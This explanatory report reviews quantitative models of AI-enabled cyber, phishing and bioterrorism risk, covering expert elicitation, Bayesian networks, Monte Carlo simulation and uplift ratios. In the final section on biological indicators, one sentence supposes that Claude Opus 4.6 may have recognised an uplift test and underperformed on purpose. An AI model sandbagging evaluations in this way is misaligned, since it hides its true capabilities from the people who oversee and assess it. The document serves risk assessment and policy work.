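Total risk fell below the baseline for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools of the time would sometimes mislead attackers or slow them down. This may be true for a top state agency that already has excellent tools and staff. In the large-company ransomware model, the chance of a successful attack rose, but lower estimates of the ransom outweighed that increase.

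The other part is an error in how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. Their intervals were often narrower and more symmetric than those in the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the best guess doesn't fall. In the small-business baseline, for example, the most likely number of groups is 10, but a long upper tail raises the mean to 18. If a simulated expert thinks AI will raise the most likely number to 12 and gives a symmetric range from 8 to 16, the mean is also 12. The mean has then fallen by a third, although the expert predicted a rise of a fifth in the most likely number.

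The same error lowered some individual parameters in other models, including the data theft and denial of service models, so the increases in the other scenarios may also be too small. One way to avoid this would be to ask each expert for a multiplier, such as "1.2 times as many groups", and apply it to the values drawn from the baseline. The uncertainty in the baseline would then be the same with and without AI.

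### Differences between the two benchmarks

In the small-business ransomware model, total risk is more sensitive to the BountyBench score than to the Cybench score, partly because the human experts' estimates were steeper for the BountyBench tasks.

The model's structure provides another explanation. The number of groups, the attempts per group and the first three attack steps all appear to depend on BountyBench, judging by the tasks mentioned in the experts' reasons. A higher BountyBench score therefore raises five parameters that the model multiplies together. If each rose by 20%, total risk would increase by a factor of about 2.5. Cybench affects fewer of the parameters that can grow without limit, so its smaller effect does not prove that it is less informative about attackers' abilities.

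### Which parameters account for the increase

To divide the increase in risk among the parameters, Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint gain among contributors. The general method switches the parameters from their baseline values to their AI values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each switch adds. They apply it to the logarithm of total risk. Because the model multiplies its parameters, their logarithms add, and every order gives the same answer:

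contribution of parameter i = ln(mean with AI / mean without AI)

If AI multiplies the number of actors by 1.5, attempts per actor by 1.2, the success rate by 2 and damage per attack by 1.1, total risk rises by a factor of almost 4. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.41, 0.18, 0.69 and 0.10, so the success rate accounts for about half of the increase, the number of actors for 29%, attempts for 13% and damage for 7%.

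None of these four parameters was the main driver in all nine models. Attempts per actor was never the largest driver, because the simulated experts thought more attacks would need more infrastructure and attract more police attention. The attack steps that mattered most were usually getting in, running malicious code, gaining administrator rights, spreading to other machines and causing the final damage. But in some models getting in made a negative contribution, even where total risk had increased.

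The contributions come from ratios of means, so the simulated experts' overly narrow intervals distort them too. A negative contribution may mean that the experts expected AI to hinder attackers, or only that they gave a symmetric range where the baseline had a long tail. A security company using these results to decide which step to defend would need to check which explanation applies.

### Which parameters account for the uncertainty

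A parameter can account for much of the increase in risk without being very uncertain. The researchers therefore also calculate Borgonovo's delta, which measures how much the distribution of total risk would change if somebody learned the true value of a parameter. In its standard form it is

δᵢ = ½ × E[ ∫ | f(y) − f(y | xᵢ) | dy ]

where f(y) is the density of total risk, f(y | xᵢ) is its density once parameter i is known, and E is the average over the parameter's possible values. A delta of 0 means that knowing the parameter would change nothing. The largest possible value is 1.

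All four parameters contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so better evidence about one of them would reduce it only a little. If four independent parameters contribute equally to the variance of log risk, learning one exactly reduces the standard deviation by 13%. Even an excellent uplift trial on one attack step would reduce it by less, because the trial would settle only part of one parameter.

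Delta is harder to interpret because each run draws every parameter from a single expert. A run with an unusually high number of actors probably drew on an expert who expects AI to have a large effect, so the other parameters are likely to be high too. Delta therefore measures disagreement between the experts as well as uncertainty about the parameter itself. The two would call for different research, because a dispute about how useful AI is to criminals could affect all four parameters at once.

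### Partial success, defenders and very large losses

Every step in these models either succeeds or fails, but real attacks can partly succeed. An attacker may encrypt only part of a network, or get in but leave traces that help defenders later. Such partial successes can cause damage that the models leave out and change the odds at later steps. The experts must also give a single probability for a step that an attacker may repeat many times, such as moving from one machine to the next, even though the step may get easier after the first success.

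The models hold defences fixed as AI improves. The researchers argue that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, which may be true of small businesses. The argument is less convincing for the saturated setting, because an AI system that can reliably find flaws in real software is also useful to the people who maintain it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* points out that attackers also adapt constantly to new defences, so models built on past data quickly go out of date. It also notes that attacks can spread across connected systems, which a model of one victim at a time would miss.

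The models probably underestimate very large losses. A PERT distribution gives no probability to values above its upper limit. In the fitted baseline for the number of groups, that limit is only about 1.7 times the 95th percentile. For damage per attack, where one disaster can cost far more than hundreds of ordinary incidents, such a limit could leave much of the expected harm out of the estimate. The researchers recommend modelling these tails separately instead of relying on experts to account for them when estimating an average.

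As in the worked example, the output describes the average year, so a 5% probability that expected damage exceeds $1 billion does not mean a 5% chance of losing $1 billion next year. A regulator who wants to limit the chance of a catastrophic year would also need to simulate how many attacks succeed and how much each one costs.

Nobody has yet tested the models against data on real incidents. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues argue that numerical predictions make such a test possible. If a model predicts ten times as much damage as the baseline and real losses don't visibly change from year to year, somebody should review the model. The test would work best for common crimes such as phishing and ransomware, because many years without sabotage of a major power grid would be compatible with a wide range of estimates.

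### Saturated benchmarks and cyber ranges

The saturated setting represents a system that can reliably solve the tasks ranked 38th of 42 by difficulty on Cybench and 47th of 47 on BountyBench, and everything easier. No system in the researchers' data came close to this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted, and the best BountyBench result for detecting flaws was 12.5%. The BountyBench leaderboard didn't yet include the newest models, so the researchers thought they had probably underestimated the state of the art.

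AI systems have improved considerably since then, so the late-2025 results shouldn't serve as estimates of current risk. Judging whether the saturated setting fits today's best systems requires their results on both benchmarks, preferably for each task and with one attempt per task. A nearly perfect Cybench score would justify changing only the Cybench node. The ransomware model would still need a BountyBench result, which affects its estimate of total risk more.

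SaferAI says it is working on additional indicators, which the models will need once AI systems saturate both benchmarks. These include cyber ranges, records of what AI systems do during tests, and incident databases. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which testers can run an attack from beginning to end, so its results would correspond more directly to the attack steps than scores on isolated puzzles do.

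A cyber range could also supply the counts of successes and failures that these models lack, which would allow Bayesian updating. Suppose the experts' distribution for a step is Beta(10, 7), with a mean of 59%, and an AI system completes the step in 16 of 20 runs on the range. If the range has no active defenders, the analyst might use a power prior to count each run as a quarter of a real attempt. The 20 runs then add 4 successes and 1 failure, and the posterior is Beta(14, 8), with a mean of 64%. The discount of one quarter is invented for this example. An actual discount would also have to account for the difference in attackers, because the range tests an AI system working alone and the model uses the success rate of criminals who have help from one.

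## A proposed Bayesian network for AI-assisted phishing

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests using Bayesian networks to judge when an AI system's cyber risk has become intolerable. The proposal centers on combining experts' estimates with field data. Its case study is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain passwords, money or access to a network.

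They object that most developers' thresholds are yes-or-no rules with vague terms such as "meaningful" and no clear baseline. A few policies include numbers. The AI company Magic refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, and an early version of OpenAI's framework referred to a doubling of productivity on cyber operations, though OpenAI later removed that reference. A network would instead estimate the probability that risk has reached a given level, and analysts could update that probability as evidence arrives.

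### The variables and their evidence

The case study starts from a sample threshold, which AI would cross if it changed attackers' methods faster than defenders could respond or rapidly transformed the threat landscape. Jackson and colleagues divide the threshold into six areas, including reconnaissance, exploit development and social engineering, and place phishing under social engineering. The phishing network's single outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

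The paper describes only some of the links. The AI system's language skill and the quality of email filters both affect the outcome, and language skill presumably does so by making the email more credible. The volume of AI-enabled phishing has four possible states and may depend on the availability of AI tools and on how well defenders detect phishing. The table matches the main variables to the kinds of evidence in the case study and to the gaps that experts would probably have to fill.

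| Variable | Possible data | Left to experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI system's skill with language | Benchmark scores | How much this skill improves a phishing email |
| Credibility of the email | Click rates in experiments | Whether real employees react in the same way |
| Type of attacker | Threat-intelligence reports | Share of each type that uses AI |
| Detection by filters | Accuracy in tests | Accuracy against attackers who adapt |
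| Speed of defenders' adaptation | Response times | Future response to new AI systems |
| Volume of attacks | Reported phishing attacks | Share of any increase due to AI |

The paper's text gives no probabilities for these variables or links, so the network can't yet produce a risk estimate. Jackson and colleagues found plenty of information while building "toy" models, but say that extracting and combining it would take much more work. They also say there is no standard method for turning test results into probabilities. Their appendix lists general cyber benchmarks, such as CyberSecEval 3, whose tests include automated social engineering.

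The most useful data are the click rates from an experiment by Heiding and colleagues that the paper cites. In that experiment, 54% of recipients clicked on links in emails from an automated AI system, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. This is a δ of about 2.2 on the log-odds scale of the worked example. But emails by human experts did about as well as the AI system's, so δ is close to zero for attackers who could already write such emails, though AI might still save them time. The network would therefore need the type of attacker as a parent of the email's credibility.

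The other figures are harder to use. Reported phishing attacks rose by 311% between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, but that period began before most people had access to chatbots, so AI can't explain the whole increase. In one test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms, but this result doesn't show how well the model would do once attackers had adapted to it.

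The network ends at an opened email, so filling in every probability would not be enough to estimate annual harm. That would also require the number of attackers, how many attempts they make, what happens after an email is opened, and the resulting damage.

### An expert's confidence as a sample size

Jackson and colleagues propose weighting experts' estimates by their confidence. The weight acts as an equivalent sample size, meaning the number of imaginary observations that the estimate is worth. Heckerman, Geiger and Chickering (2013), in *Learning Bayesian Networks*, define it as the number of cases a person has in effect seen since being completely ignorant of the subject. If an expert estimates a probability m with an equivalent sample size N′, and k of n field cases are successes, the posterior mean is

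(N′m + k) / (N′ + n)

Suppose an expert thinks 30% of employees would open a certain type of malicious email, and we give this estimate the weight of 10 observations. The prior is then Beta(3, 7). If 20 of 100 employees in field data open such an email, the posterior is Beta(23, 87), with a mean of about 21% and a 95% credible interval of 14% to 29%. If we instead give the estimate the weight of 100 observations, the prior is Beta(30, 70), the posterior mean is 25%, and the interval is 19% to 31%.

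In a network, these observations have to cover many combinations of circumstances. Heckerman and colleagues multiply the overall equivalent sample size by the probability of each combination, so expert knowledge equivalent to 100 cases counts as only five cases for a combination that occurs 5% of the time. Field data are also spread across combinations. If the outcome depends on four variables with three states each, its probability table has 81 rows, and 100 field cases average little more than one per row.

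Too much confidence in a wrong prior makes a network less accurate. Heckerman and colleagues showed this with a 36-node medical network whose true probabilities they knew. They drew sets of 100 cases from it, made a flawed prior by adding errors to a copy, and tried to recover the original from the cases and the prior. More weight on a correct prior always helped, but with a flawed prior, accuracy was highest at an intermediate weight, equivalent to 16 cases for one fairly noisy prior. If the analyst learns the network's arrows from data, the weight can also affect which arrows it contains, as *On Sensitivity of the MAP Bayesian Network Structure* (2012) explains.

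Experts' stated confidence is a weak basis for setting this weight. There is no natural way to convert "fairly confident" into 10 or 100 observations, and an overconfident expert would get more influence than a better-informed, more cautious one. In the nine-expert ransomware study, some experts gave ranges of almost the same width whether or not they agreed with the group. Combining the judgments of experts who have read the same industry report would also count its evidence more than once, and Jackson and colleagues warn that such reports may exaggerate phishing to increase demand for security products.

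Showing experts the range that a weight implies would help. A Beta(3, 7) prior means being 90% sure that the true rate is between about 10% and 55%, whereas Beta(30, 70) narrows this to about 23% to 38%. Many people who would accept the second weight in the abstract might reject that range. Calibration questions of the kind Cooke uses could then show whether an expert's ranges can be used without adjustment. *Combining opinions for use in Bayesian Networks* (Farr, Mengersen and colleagues, 2019) offers another option, a measurement-error approach. Such models generally treat an answer as the true value plus an error, and the size of the error determines the answer's weight.

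Field data can also warrant less than full weight. Data from a hundred employees in a company's phishing drill is weaker evidence about real attacks than data from a hundred actual victims, and a power prior could discount it.

### Filling in missing data

The formula above requires complete records, but incident reports often leave out important facts, such as whether AI wrote the email. Jackson and colleagues suggest the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm for incomplete data. It starts with a guess at the probabilities and then repeats two steps. The expectation step uses the current probabilities to estimate how the incomplete records divide among the possible values of the missing facts. The maximisation step recalculates the probabilities as if those estimated counts had been observed.

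Suppose investigators know whether AI or a person wrote each of 100 emails. Recipients opened 20 of the 50 that AI wrote and 5 of the 50 that people wrote. They also opened 30 of another 100 emails whose origin is unknown. From the known emails, investigators could start by estimating that recipients open 40% of AI-written emails and 10% of human-written ones, and that the two types are equally common.

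In the expectation step, Bayes' theorem gives an opened email an 80% chance of being AI-written and an unopened one a 40% chance. The 30 opened emails therefore count as 24 from AI and 6 from people, and the 70 unopened emails count as 28 from AI and 42 from people. In the maximisation step, the open rate for AI-written emails is (20 + 24) / (50 + 52) = 44/102, or 43%, and the rate for emails written by people is 11/98, or 11%. Another round leaves these figures unchanged, so the algorithm has converged, although larger networks usually take many rounds.

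This basic version maximises the likelihood and ignores the experts' judgements. To include them, the analyst adds the experts' imaginary observations to the counts in the maximisation step. The result is still a single best estimate, and treating the filled-in records as real observations would make the estimate look too certain.

EM also assumes that the known emails are a fair guide to the unknown ones. This is doubtful here, because investigators probably recognise AI-written emails most easily when they are clumsy. If the more convincing ones are among the unknowns, the algorithm will underestimate how often people open AI-written emails.

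If nobody knew the origin of any email, the data could not determine separate opening rates for AI and human emails. An overall opening rate of 30% could mean that AI wrote half the emails and recipients opened 50% of those and 10% of the human ones. It could equally mean that AI wrote a quarter of the emails and recipients opened 90% of those and 10% of the human ones. The solution EM reached would depend on its starting guess. Adding the experts' prior would make one solution more probable than the other, but that preference would come entirely from the experts.

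### Testing whether the network is valid

A network can fit its data and still misrepresent how phishing works. Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013), in *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, borrow seven tests from psychometrics, which faces the same problem of measuring things nobody can observe directly. They developed the framework while modelling how long passengers take to get through Australian airports. Jackson and colleagues adapt five of the tests for cyber risk:

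| Test | Question | What passing would show | Possible with present incident data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomological | Does the structure match established models of attacks? | It fits existing knowledge | Yes, from the literature alone |
| Face | Do specialists think it measures what it should? | It looks reasonable to them | Yes, without incident data |
| Content | Does it include all the important variables? | It has no obvious gaps | Yes, from reports and specialists |
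| Concurrent | Do its results agree with other measures of risk? | It is consistent with those measures | Only in part |
| Predictive | Does it predict new incidents? | It can forecast real events | Only for outcomes that organisations count |

The first three tests could start now because they need little more than the variables and arrows, but the last two need a network with probabilities. Pitchforth and Mengersen recommend examining the structure, the choice of states and the probabilities separately before running predictive tests.

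They consider face validity the weakest type, especially if the experts who built the network also judge it. It's better to reserve some experts as independent reviewers. Content validity also applies to each variable's states. For example, a variable with the states "more than twelve people" and "fewer than twelve people" has no state for exactly twelve.

The concurrent test could easily become circular, because Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the network's results with red-team exercises but also want red-team results as inputs. If the same exercises served both purposes, agreement would be weak evidence that the network is accurate. SaferAI's phishing model is another possible comparison, but its estimates come from simulated experts, and nobody has checked it against incidents either.

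The proposed predictive test is whether the network would have predicted cases such as a 2025 campaign in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations. One incident is weak evidence about a probability. If one model had assigned the campaign a 40% chance and another 10%, its occurrence would favour the first by a factor of only four. Anyone building the network today also knows about the campaign and may choose variables that explain it. Publishing forecasts of phishing reports for the next few quarters would be a fairer test, though the reports rarely show whether AI was involved.

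Some predictive tests need no incident data. Pitchforth and Mengersen suggest setting variables to extreme values, where the right answer is obvious. If filters block every malicious email, for instance, the probability that an employee opens one should be zero. Passing these tests would rule out some mistakes but would not show that the network's estimates are accurate at ordinary values.

### Scarce data and Monte Carlo simulation

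Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because they think networks can give meaningful results from scarce data, while simulation typically needs historical data to define its distributions. But simulation is a method of calculation that analysts can use to evaluate a Bayesian network. SaferAI's researchers do this in their nine cyber models, and they get many of the distributions from experts.

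Simulation can also update probabilities on evidence. In 10,000 runs of the three-node network introduced at the start, the AI system passes the benchmark task in about 3,800, and it is highly capable in about 2,400 of those. Discarding the runs in which it fails gives a 63% probability of high capability, the same result as Bayes' theorem. This method becomes slow when the evidence is improbable, because it discards nearly every run, but it requires no more historical data than the network does.

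When data are scarce, even a sensible-looking estimate mainly reflects what the expert already believed, whichever way the analyst calculates it. If only five employees have received the email and none opened it, the expert's 30% estimate falls to 20% if the prior has an equivalent sample size of 10, but only to 29% if that size is 100.

The structure lets data on filters improve the estimate for the whole attack, even if no dataset covers an attack from beginning to end. Jackson and colleagues point to similar uses in ecology, shipping and chemical plants, where accidents are too rare to model directly. The arrows also show where experts disagree, an advantage that *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about SaferAI's models, emphasises. A simulation with the same variables and dependencies would have these advantages too. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data may still be too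 scarce for a complex network to determine whether a system has crossed a threshold.

### Turning a posterior into a threshold

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, says developers' current frameworks rely on capability thresholds. In the Berkeley proposal, the network's final node would have states such as "Low", "Medium", "High" and "Intolerable", each with a probability. A sensitivity analysis could show which capability improvement would most raise the probability of "Intolerable".

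Someone still has to decide what counts as intolerable and how probable it must be before the developer acts. Jackson and colleagues regard the first as a question for society and call for governance rules that connect probabilities to actions. A probabilistic threshold therefore still needs a cutoff, but the rule can take account of uncertainty and the cost of mistakes. If a restriction costs C and would prevent a loss of L when the risk is intolerable, it is worth imposing when

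P(intolerable) > C / L

Suppose a regulator calls the risk intolerable if employees open more than 30% of the malicious emails in the earlier example. The restriction costs $3 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million, so the regulator would impose it if the probability of a rate above 30% exceeds 3%. That posterior probability is about 1.5% if the expert's estimate is worth 10 observations and about 5.5% if it is worth 100, so the regulator would impose the restriction only in the second case. The field data and the expert's best guess are the same in both cases. The regulator should therefore settle the experts' weights before seeing their effect on the decision, and check whether other reasonable weights would reverse it.

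## Models of biological attack risk

The phishing network could draw on reported attacks and experiments with real recipients, but there are almost no biological attacks to count. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put the modern rate of successful sophisticated attacks at effectively zero, and the few known cases vary widely. The possible harm is also far greater than in most cyberattacks, so even a very small probability matters.

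The evidence about AI is also fragmentary. In cybersecurity, researchers can test a whole attack on a cyber range. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step cyber-range attack in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. They found no equivalent test in biology, where most tests cover only knowledge or one part of the laboratory work.

### Learning from attacks that haven't happened

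Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on the risk. The record gives very little information about where the risk lies below that bound. Suppose three analysts estimate the annual rate of attacks that cause an epidemic, each with a Gamma(1, β) prior. As with the red-team hours, T years without an attack lower the mean from 1/β to 1/(β + T). The table uses invented figures of 50 years without such an attack and a million deaths per attack.

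| Prior mean | Mean after 50 quiet years | Expected deaths per year | Mean if an attack occurs in year 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.095% | 950 | 0.19% |
| 1% | 0.67% | 6,700 | 1.3% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 17,000 | 3.3% |

The years without an attack cut the highest estimate by a factor of six but the lowest by only 5%. The probability of 50 years without an attack is 95% if the true annual rate is 0.1% and 61% if it is 1%, so such a record is only weak evidence for one rate over the other, even though they differ tenfold. It would take 1,000 years without an attack to halve the first analyst's estimate. An attack would double all three estimates and leave the ratios between them almost unchanged.

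The record is even less informative about AI, because capable systems have existed for only a few of those years. If only the last three years are relevant, the posterior means are 0.1%, 0.97% and 7.7%, which are close to the prior means.

### An estimate built from six parameters

Since the overall rate is so uncertain, an analyst can divide it into parts that are easier to estimate. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does this for GovAI, a research organisation. He considers one scenario, in which an individual or very small group tries to start an epidemic with a virus made in a laboratory:

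deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × attempts per person per year × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

Operational success means overcoming obstacles outside the laboratory, such as detection by the police. The table shows his central values for three groups. Where there are two values, the second applies if AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates in a trial to make a known virus, and if an expert panel rates an AI-assisted attack plan as satisfactory.

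| Group | People | Laboratory success | Operational success | Attempts per million capable people per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

He puts the chance that an attack causes an epidemic at 20% and the deaths from one at 2.5 million. (His summary table labels operational success as the share of people "caught or stopped", but his calculation treats it as the share who succeed.)

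Multiplying the central values gives an epidemic probability of about 0.16% a year without the AI thresholds and 1.1% with them. Righetti's Monte Carlo simulation gives 0.15% (90% credible interval 0.02% to 1.4%) without the thresholds and 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) with them.

The sevenfold increase in risk is smaller than the elevenfold rise in graduates' laboratory success. If only graduates' success changed, the risk would rise by a factor of 2.9, because PhDs account for about three quarters of the baseline. Adding the other two groups' improved laboratory success raises the factor to 4.2. The rest of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that graduates and others become twice as willing to try once AI improves their chances. No benchmark or uplift trial measures that willingness.

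### Where the priors come from

Righetti sets each parameter by judgement after comparing several kinds of evidence. For operational success, one source he uses is a database of attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Terrorists succeeded in 263 of 581 cases (45%), but individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in only 10 of 48 (21%). He raises his estimates because people who can manage the laboratory work are probably more capable than average.

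The size of that adjustment is unclear because his text puts operational success for novices at 50%, but the model's tables use 26%. With 50%, the hand calculation gives an annual epidemic probability of about 2% after AI passes the thresholds, nearly double the earlier figure.

The willingness to attempt an attack is even harder to estimate. Comparable biological cases suggest about 0.01 attempts per million people per year. Plots to assassinate US presidents, which Righetti uses as another comparison, suggest about 0.08 per million. The estimate therefore varies eightfold depending on the reference class, and neither class matches the event in question. Public records also miss attempts. For one toxin, they show about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people intend to use it.

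He also had survey forecasts for this parameter, but gave them little weight because some were so high that he suspected respondents had misread the question. The model has no likelihood function, and he doesn't calculate how much each source moves the estimate. Readers who disagree with his weighting can change the parameters in an online version, but they can't recover the weights he used.

### Medians, means and reviewers

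Righetti reports 2,000 "expected" deaths a year at baseline (interval 146 to 35,000) and 14,000 if AI passes the thresholds (interval 1,200 to 305,000). Both estimates are medians of the simulated values. If the distributions are roughly lognormal, the intervals imply means about four times as high, or 8,000 and 58,000.

This affects the policy conclusion. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion, at $8.75 million per life, and notes that this total meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The difference between the means would be about 50,000 deaths, or more than $400 billion.

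Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their median probability of an epidemic rose from 0.1% a year at baseline (0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% with the thresholds passed (0.1% to 3.3%). Their median estimate of annual deaths rose from 2,000 (100 to 68,000) to 8,000 (550 to 250,000). By Righetti's method, the 6,000 additional deaths would be valued at about $50 billion, below the $100 billion line.

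The reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning first, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. Some of their 90% ranges for the same parameter didn't overlap. The group interval doesn't show this disagreement because it runs from the median of the reviewers' 5th percentiles to the median of their 95th percentiles. A mixture of their distributions, like the one SaferAI used for cyber risk, would preserve it.

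### Asking for the probability directly

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 highly rated generalist forecasters to estimate the final probability directly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and a 1.5% chance if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

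The experts also thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus, but 0.4% if developers also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

These figures resemble Righetti's but don't confirm them. He used answers from the same survey in setting his parameters, so combining the two estimates as independent evidence would count those answers twice. The estimates also cover different events, since his model includes only attacks by individuals and very small groups that cause at least 10,000 deaths.

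The individual forecasts behind these medians vary very widely. When the Forecasting Research Institute later asked 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028, the median was again 0.3%, but the lower quartile was 0.005% and the upper quartile 1%. The highest quarter of forecasts were therefore at least 200 times as high as the lowest quarter.

Conditional forecasts must also be consistent with the unconditional one. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the test must think the chance of passing is at most 20%, because the overall figure is a weighted average over both outcomes. Most respondents expected AI to pass only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched a top team by April 2025. A forecaster with these views should then have raised the overall estimate to about 1.5%, yet the later survey's median was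 no higher than before.

The two surveys had different respondents and slightly different questions, so the respondents weren't necessarily inconsistent. A plausible explanation is that people take a test less seriously once an AI system has passed it. If so, conditional forecasts can overstate how much experts will think the risk has risen once the condition is met.

In the later survey, 65 people answered again after seeing the actual results of the novice laboratory trial. Of these, 26 lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Someone who made that change because of the trial alone must have judged its result about two thirds as likely if there is an outbreak in 2028 as if there isn't. However, respondents had also seen each other's forecasts, and nobody wrote down a likelihood.

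### Indicators for each stage of an attack

Anterola and colleagues want all developers to share a minimum threshold based on the risk that AI adds. For biology, they divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. Information is the main barrier at the first stage, and later barriers are mostly hands-on skill, physical access and institutional checks such as screening. As in the cyber models, the attack's chance of success is the product of the stages' conditional probabilities, which here also depend on the type of attacker.

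In one assessment of seven possible indicators, none was at once unsaturated, accepted by several organisations and relevant to the whole attack. Written questions about biological threats are saturated, but the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers laboratory troubleshooting, is not. The best AI systems score about 52% on the VCT, compared with about 22% for experts. Anthropic's uplift trials with experts seem the most relevant to risk, but other organisations can't replicate them.

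The next table shows the main entries in their comparison of model generations, in order of release:

| AI system | Release | VCT score | Written threat questions | Uplift trial or nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Aug 2024 | ~30% | Partly saturated | No significant uplift |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | ~35% | Nearly saturated | 1.82 times |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | ~41% | Saturated | Expert red-teaming |
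| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | ~38% | Saturated | 1.97 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | ~42% | Saturated | Slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | ~52% | Not reported | "Modest" uplift |
| Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | No plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |

The GPT-4o row is doubtful because Anterola and colleagues cite, for its uplift result, a RAND study that Righetti dates to 2023, before GPT-4o's release. The last column also mixes trial results with red-teaming and expert judgements, so its entries don't show a trend.

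Anterola and colleagues conclude that uplift is large for information, substantial for design and troubleshooting, and low and uncertain for the attack as a whole. The evidence for the last conclusion is thin. The ratios of 1.82 and 1.97 compare protocol scores, and a protocol that scores twice as high isn't necessarily twice as likely to work. The ratios also come from small samples and have no confidence intervals. Their difference would be statistically significant only if each had a standard error below about 3%. The apparent decline with Opus 4.6 could also be chance, or the model might have recognised the test and underperformed.

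Anterola and colleagues don't calculate a posterior. They assign no probabilities to the biological stages and no values to the number of attempts or casualties. They call such stage estimates "structured expert priors rather than empirical posteriors", because there are no attacks to check them against.

To obtain those priors, experts would have to estimate uplift at each stage. A consortium led by FAR.AI is working on this under the EU's AI Act, and SaferAI leads its risk modelling. SaferAI's use of simulated experts would be harder to check in biology than in cybersecurity. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists calibration against known outcomes as unresolved.

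### Why stage-level uplift doesn't multiply

Multiplying uplift ratios across stages is valid only if each ratio describes people who have already passed the earlier stages. Trials usually let everyone attempt every task, which gives a different ratio.

Suppose that 10% of attackers are skilled and succeed at each of three stages 80% of the time, while the other 90% succeed at each stage 10% of the time. AI doubles the unskilled group's rate to 20% and doesn't help the skilled group. If everyone attempts every stage separately, the average success rate at each stage rises from 17% to 26%, a ratio of 1.53. Multiplying three such ratios gives 3.6, but the true uplift is only 1.12:

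| Stage | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17% | 26% | 1.53 |
| Second, after passing the first | 43% | 38% | 0.90 |
| Third, after passing both | 71% | 58% | 0.82 |
| All three | 5.2% | 5.8% | 1.12 |

The ratios for the later stages are below 1 even though AI makes nobody less capable. With AI, more unskilled people pass the first stage, so those who reach the second are less able on average. Righetti allows for this by judgement, leaving operational success unchanged in his AI scenario because he expects AI's help to roughly cancel out the lower average ability of the people who get that far.

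Success rates cannot exceed 100%, which capped the possible uplift on pipetting in the novice trial and also limits how much improving one stage can raise the success rate of a whole attack. If an attack requires three stages with success rates of 80%, 30% and 5%, it succeeds 1.2% of the time. Raising the first rate to 100% increases this to 1.5%, while doubling the last increases it to 2.4%. High scores on written questions are therefore weak evidence of total risk if information is no longer the main obstacle.

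That reassurance holds only if the hard stages stay hard. Anterola and colleagues think biological design software and laboratory automation are already making some of them easier. They also point out that attackers may have several ways to pass a stage. Three routes with a 5% chance of success each give a 14% chance of passing if they are independent, but only about 5% if the same lack of skill blocks them all. Anterola and colleagues leave open which assumption is right.

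Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that would apply if the 90th percentile of the simulated uplift in total success exceeded a limit such as 2, with the uplift concentrated at the hard stages. With a limit of 2, a developer would have to act on a 10% chance that AI more than doubles attackers' success. If the novice trial's estimates are roughly lognormal, the 90th percentile is about 2.1 for a typical task and 1.9 for the core sequence, so whether the limit is exceeded depends on which estimate is used. Anterola and colleagues also want the uplift at the hard stages to be statistically significant, but greater uncertainty makes significance harder to reach while making the 90th percentile more likely to exceed the limit.

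### How a system card combines the evidence

Developers currently reach their conclusions without such a calculation. Anthropic's policy requires "a compelling argument" that a model doesn't significantly increase the likelihood of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams, but it doesn't specify in advance which test results would meet that requirement. Anthropic decides this in the system card, the report that accompanies a model's release.

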